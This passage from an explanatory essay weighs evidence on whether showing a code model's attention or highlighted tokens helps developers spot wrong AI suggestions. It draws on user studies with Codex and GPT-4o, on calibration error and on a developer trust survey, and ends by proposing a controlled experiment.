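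A tool could calculate a separate attention pattern for each suggestion, but this would help developers only if correct and wrong suggestions had different patterns. Suppose 80 of 100 suggestions are correct, and the pattern looks sensible for 90 percent of the correct ones and 85 percent of the wrong ones. Then 72 correct and 17 wrong suggestions look sensible, so a sensible-looking suggestion is correct 81 percent of the time, barely more than the 80 percent a developer could assume without seeing the pattern. If only 30 percent of the wrong ones looked sensible, the figure would be 92 percent. Only 8 of the 22 suggestions with odd patterns would then be correct, so an odd pattern would be a serious warning.

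The available evidence suggests that attention does little to show developers when a recommendation is wrong. In code refinement, the attention scores for easy inputs that the model got wrong were almost the same as for the whole test set. Even with whole attention maps, Katzy and colleagues could predict identifier errors only slightly better than by guessing.

### What programmers do with highlighted tokens

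No published study seems to have shown developers how much attention each token type receives and then measured which suggestions they accepted. Students in the study by Kou and colleagues rated highlighted words, but their ratings don't show whether the highlights would have helped them catch an incorrect program.

The closest experiment highlights tokens by uncertainty. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three Python tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

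| Average result | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| The same tokens left unchanged when not highlighted | | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | | 2.9 | 3.9 |

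Highlighting low-probability tokens had no detectable benefit, and programmers edited those tokens about as often without the highlights. Highlighting the tokens most likely to be edited made programmers faster than highlighting low-probability tokens did, and led them to make their changes there. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

The researchers based the likely-edit highlights on corrections that other programmers had already made to the same solutions, which a real tool would not have. Nine programmers made these corrections, six for each task, and the researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. The experiment therefore shows what nearly ideal highlights can do. The highlights may also have encouraged some people to stop too early. In one task, the only highlighted token was a superfluous "0", and deleting it was enough to pass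 the tests but left a bug in a rare case. The three people who made this mistake with the highlight submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for the two who made it without any highlights. This is only weak evidence because so few people were involved.

Low probability failed as a signal because it often means that there are several good options. Suppose a model writing `readFile` assigns equal probability to the variable names `content`, `text` and `data`. Each has a probability of about 0.33, which is below the study's threshold of 0.694, so the tool highlights an acceptable name. If the model then writes `filename` with a probability of 0.95 where it should call `load`, the tool doesn't highlight the error.

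A display of attention by token type would probably have a similar problem. A summarization model's display would emphasize the method name for most functions, whether the summary was right or wrong. The likely-edit highlights worked better because they came from data about what to change, which is what programmers wanted to know. Tool developers could train an error predictor that takes attention as one of its inputs, but then showing programmers the prediction would make more sense than showing them the attention.

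### Explanations of code reviews

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said about their trust with what they did. The researchers recruited 34 people online, about half of them working as developers, and showed each one nine real changes to Python code. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Each participant saw three changes with the recommendation alone, three with reasons added, and three with reasons, highlighted code and detailed explanations.

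| Display | Stated trust, from 1 to 5 | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| With reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| With reasons, highlights and details | 3.99 | 77.5% |

People trusted the fullest display most but followed it less often than the display with only reasons. That difference isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance. A programming error also made some pairings of tasks and displays more common than others, so differences between the tasks may have affected the results.

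In Gao and colleagues' study, participants disagreed with GPT-4o's recommendation in 23 of 102 cases with the fullest display and 11 of 102 with reasons alone. By the study's standard, every disagreement was a mistake, because the recommendation always matched the project's real decision. The researchers suggest that people examine recommendations more closely when given details, and that disagreeing more often may reflect better calibrated trust. But closer examination helps only when some recommendations are wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment didn't test that case.

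The experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues has the opposite limitation. All their code suggestions contained errors, so they could measure whether highlights help people correct bad code, but not whether highlights make people doubt good code. Neither experiment tests both parts of appropriate reliance.

The highlights in the code-review study didn't come from attention either. GPT-4o selected them in response to a second prompt, after it had written its review, so they may not show what determined the recommendation. Participants still reported the most trust when they saw the highlights, and an attention display could also raise trust without accurately showing how the model reached its recommendation. Gao and colleagues considered SHAP and a similar method, LIME, but rejected them partly because developers would find the output hard to interpret. Raw attention weights would be no easier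 to interpret.

### Tests, confidence and review

Programmers already have better ways than attention to judge a single suggestion. A unit test runs the code and checks what it does, regardless of how the model produced it. But tests can miss errors. In the task with the extra "0", 8 of the 30 programmers made a fix that passed the tests but left the bug.

A confidence score could tell programmers which suggestions to check most carefully. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the suggestions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, researchers group suggestions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

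$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\rvert$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the share of suggestions in each confidence group. Suppose a model gives 50 suggestions a confidence of 0.9 and 35 of them are correct, and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.6 and 30 are correct. The model is overconfident by 0.2 in the first group and well calibrated in the second, so the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

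Good calibration isn't enough to make a score useful. In this example, 65 percent of the suggestions are correct, so a model that gave every suggestion a confidence of 0.65 would have no calibration error, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose between suggestions. A useful score also has to be higher for correct suggestions than for wrong ones. Even then, a single score for a whole piece of code doesn't show where the error is, which is why participants in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues disliked it and preferred shading on the doubtful parts.

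Human review can catch problems that tests and scores miss, such as code that works but doesn't do what the project needs. It takes time, and people sometimes skip it. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, describes programmers who accept code without enough checking and others who reject correct code because it is complex or unexplained. It reports that live programming, which lets people see the effects of code as they edit it, may reduce both problems by making code easier to check.

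### What developers say they trust

The latest large survey also suggests that checking matters. In Stack Overflow (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools in their work, including output other than code.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
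| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31 percent in 2025 to more than 87 percent. Much of this rise probably comes from a change in wording. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, the 2025 figure was about trust in the accuracy of AI output. Now, someone who trusts AI only when she can check the result also counts as trusting it. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are also not a random sample of developers, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

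In the same survey, 93 percent said it was at least somewhat important that AI tools cite their sources. A developer can open a cited source and check the claim, but an attention pattern gives her nothing comparable to check. Developers also seem to use AI most where checking is easy. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

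### Model builders, auditors and end users

Average attention by token type is more useful to people who build or audit models than to people who use them, because it describes the model as a whole. Builders want to know how a new version differs from the last one, and auditors want to know which weaknesses to test for. If a summarization model gives method names an unusual amount of attention, an auditor can rename the methods in 1,000 functions and count how many summaries become wrong. Programmers rarely have the time for such tests, correct answers to check the results against, or access to a closed model's attention weights.

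Users want reasons too, and they know things about their code that an auditor doesn't. Participants in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues complained that a highlight didn't tell them whether to delete the token, add something or rewrite the line, and they asked for explanations. The programmer who wrote `readFile` knows that a summary should depend on `load`, so she might notice if the model had ignored it. But noticing a flaw in an explanation doesn't always lead to a better decision. In the code-review study, one participant noticed that the model's reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation, and overrode a recommendation that was correct by the study's standard.

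This reply supports explanations of single suggestions, not averages by token type. An audit could still help users if they saw its result as a plain warning, such as "This model's summaries often follow the method name, so check the body when the name is vague." Nobody seems to have compared such a warning with an attention display.

An experiment could test whether seeing a model's attention helps developers judge its code suggestions, half of which would be wrong. Some developers would see no explanation, some a warning, some the model's real attention, and some attention copied from a different function. The researchers would count how many correct and how many wrong suggestions each group accepted. If the copied attention raised acceptance as much as the real attention did, the display would be making developers more likely to accept suggestions without helping them tell which ones are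 correct.
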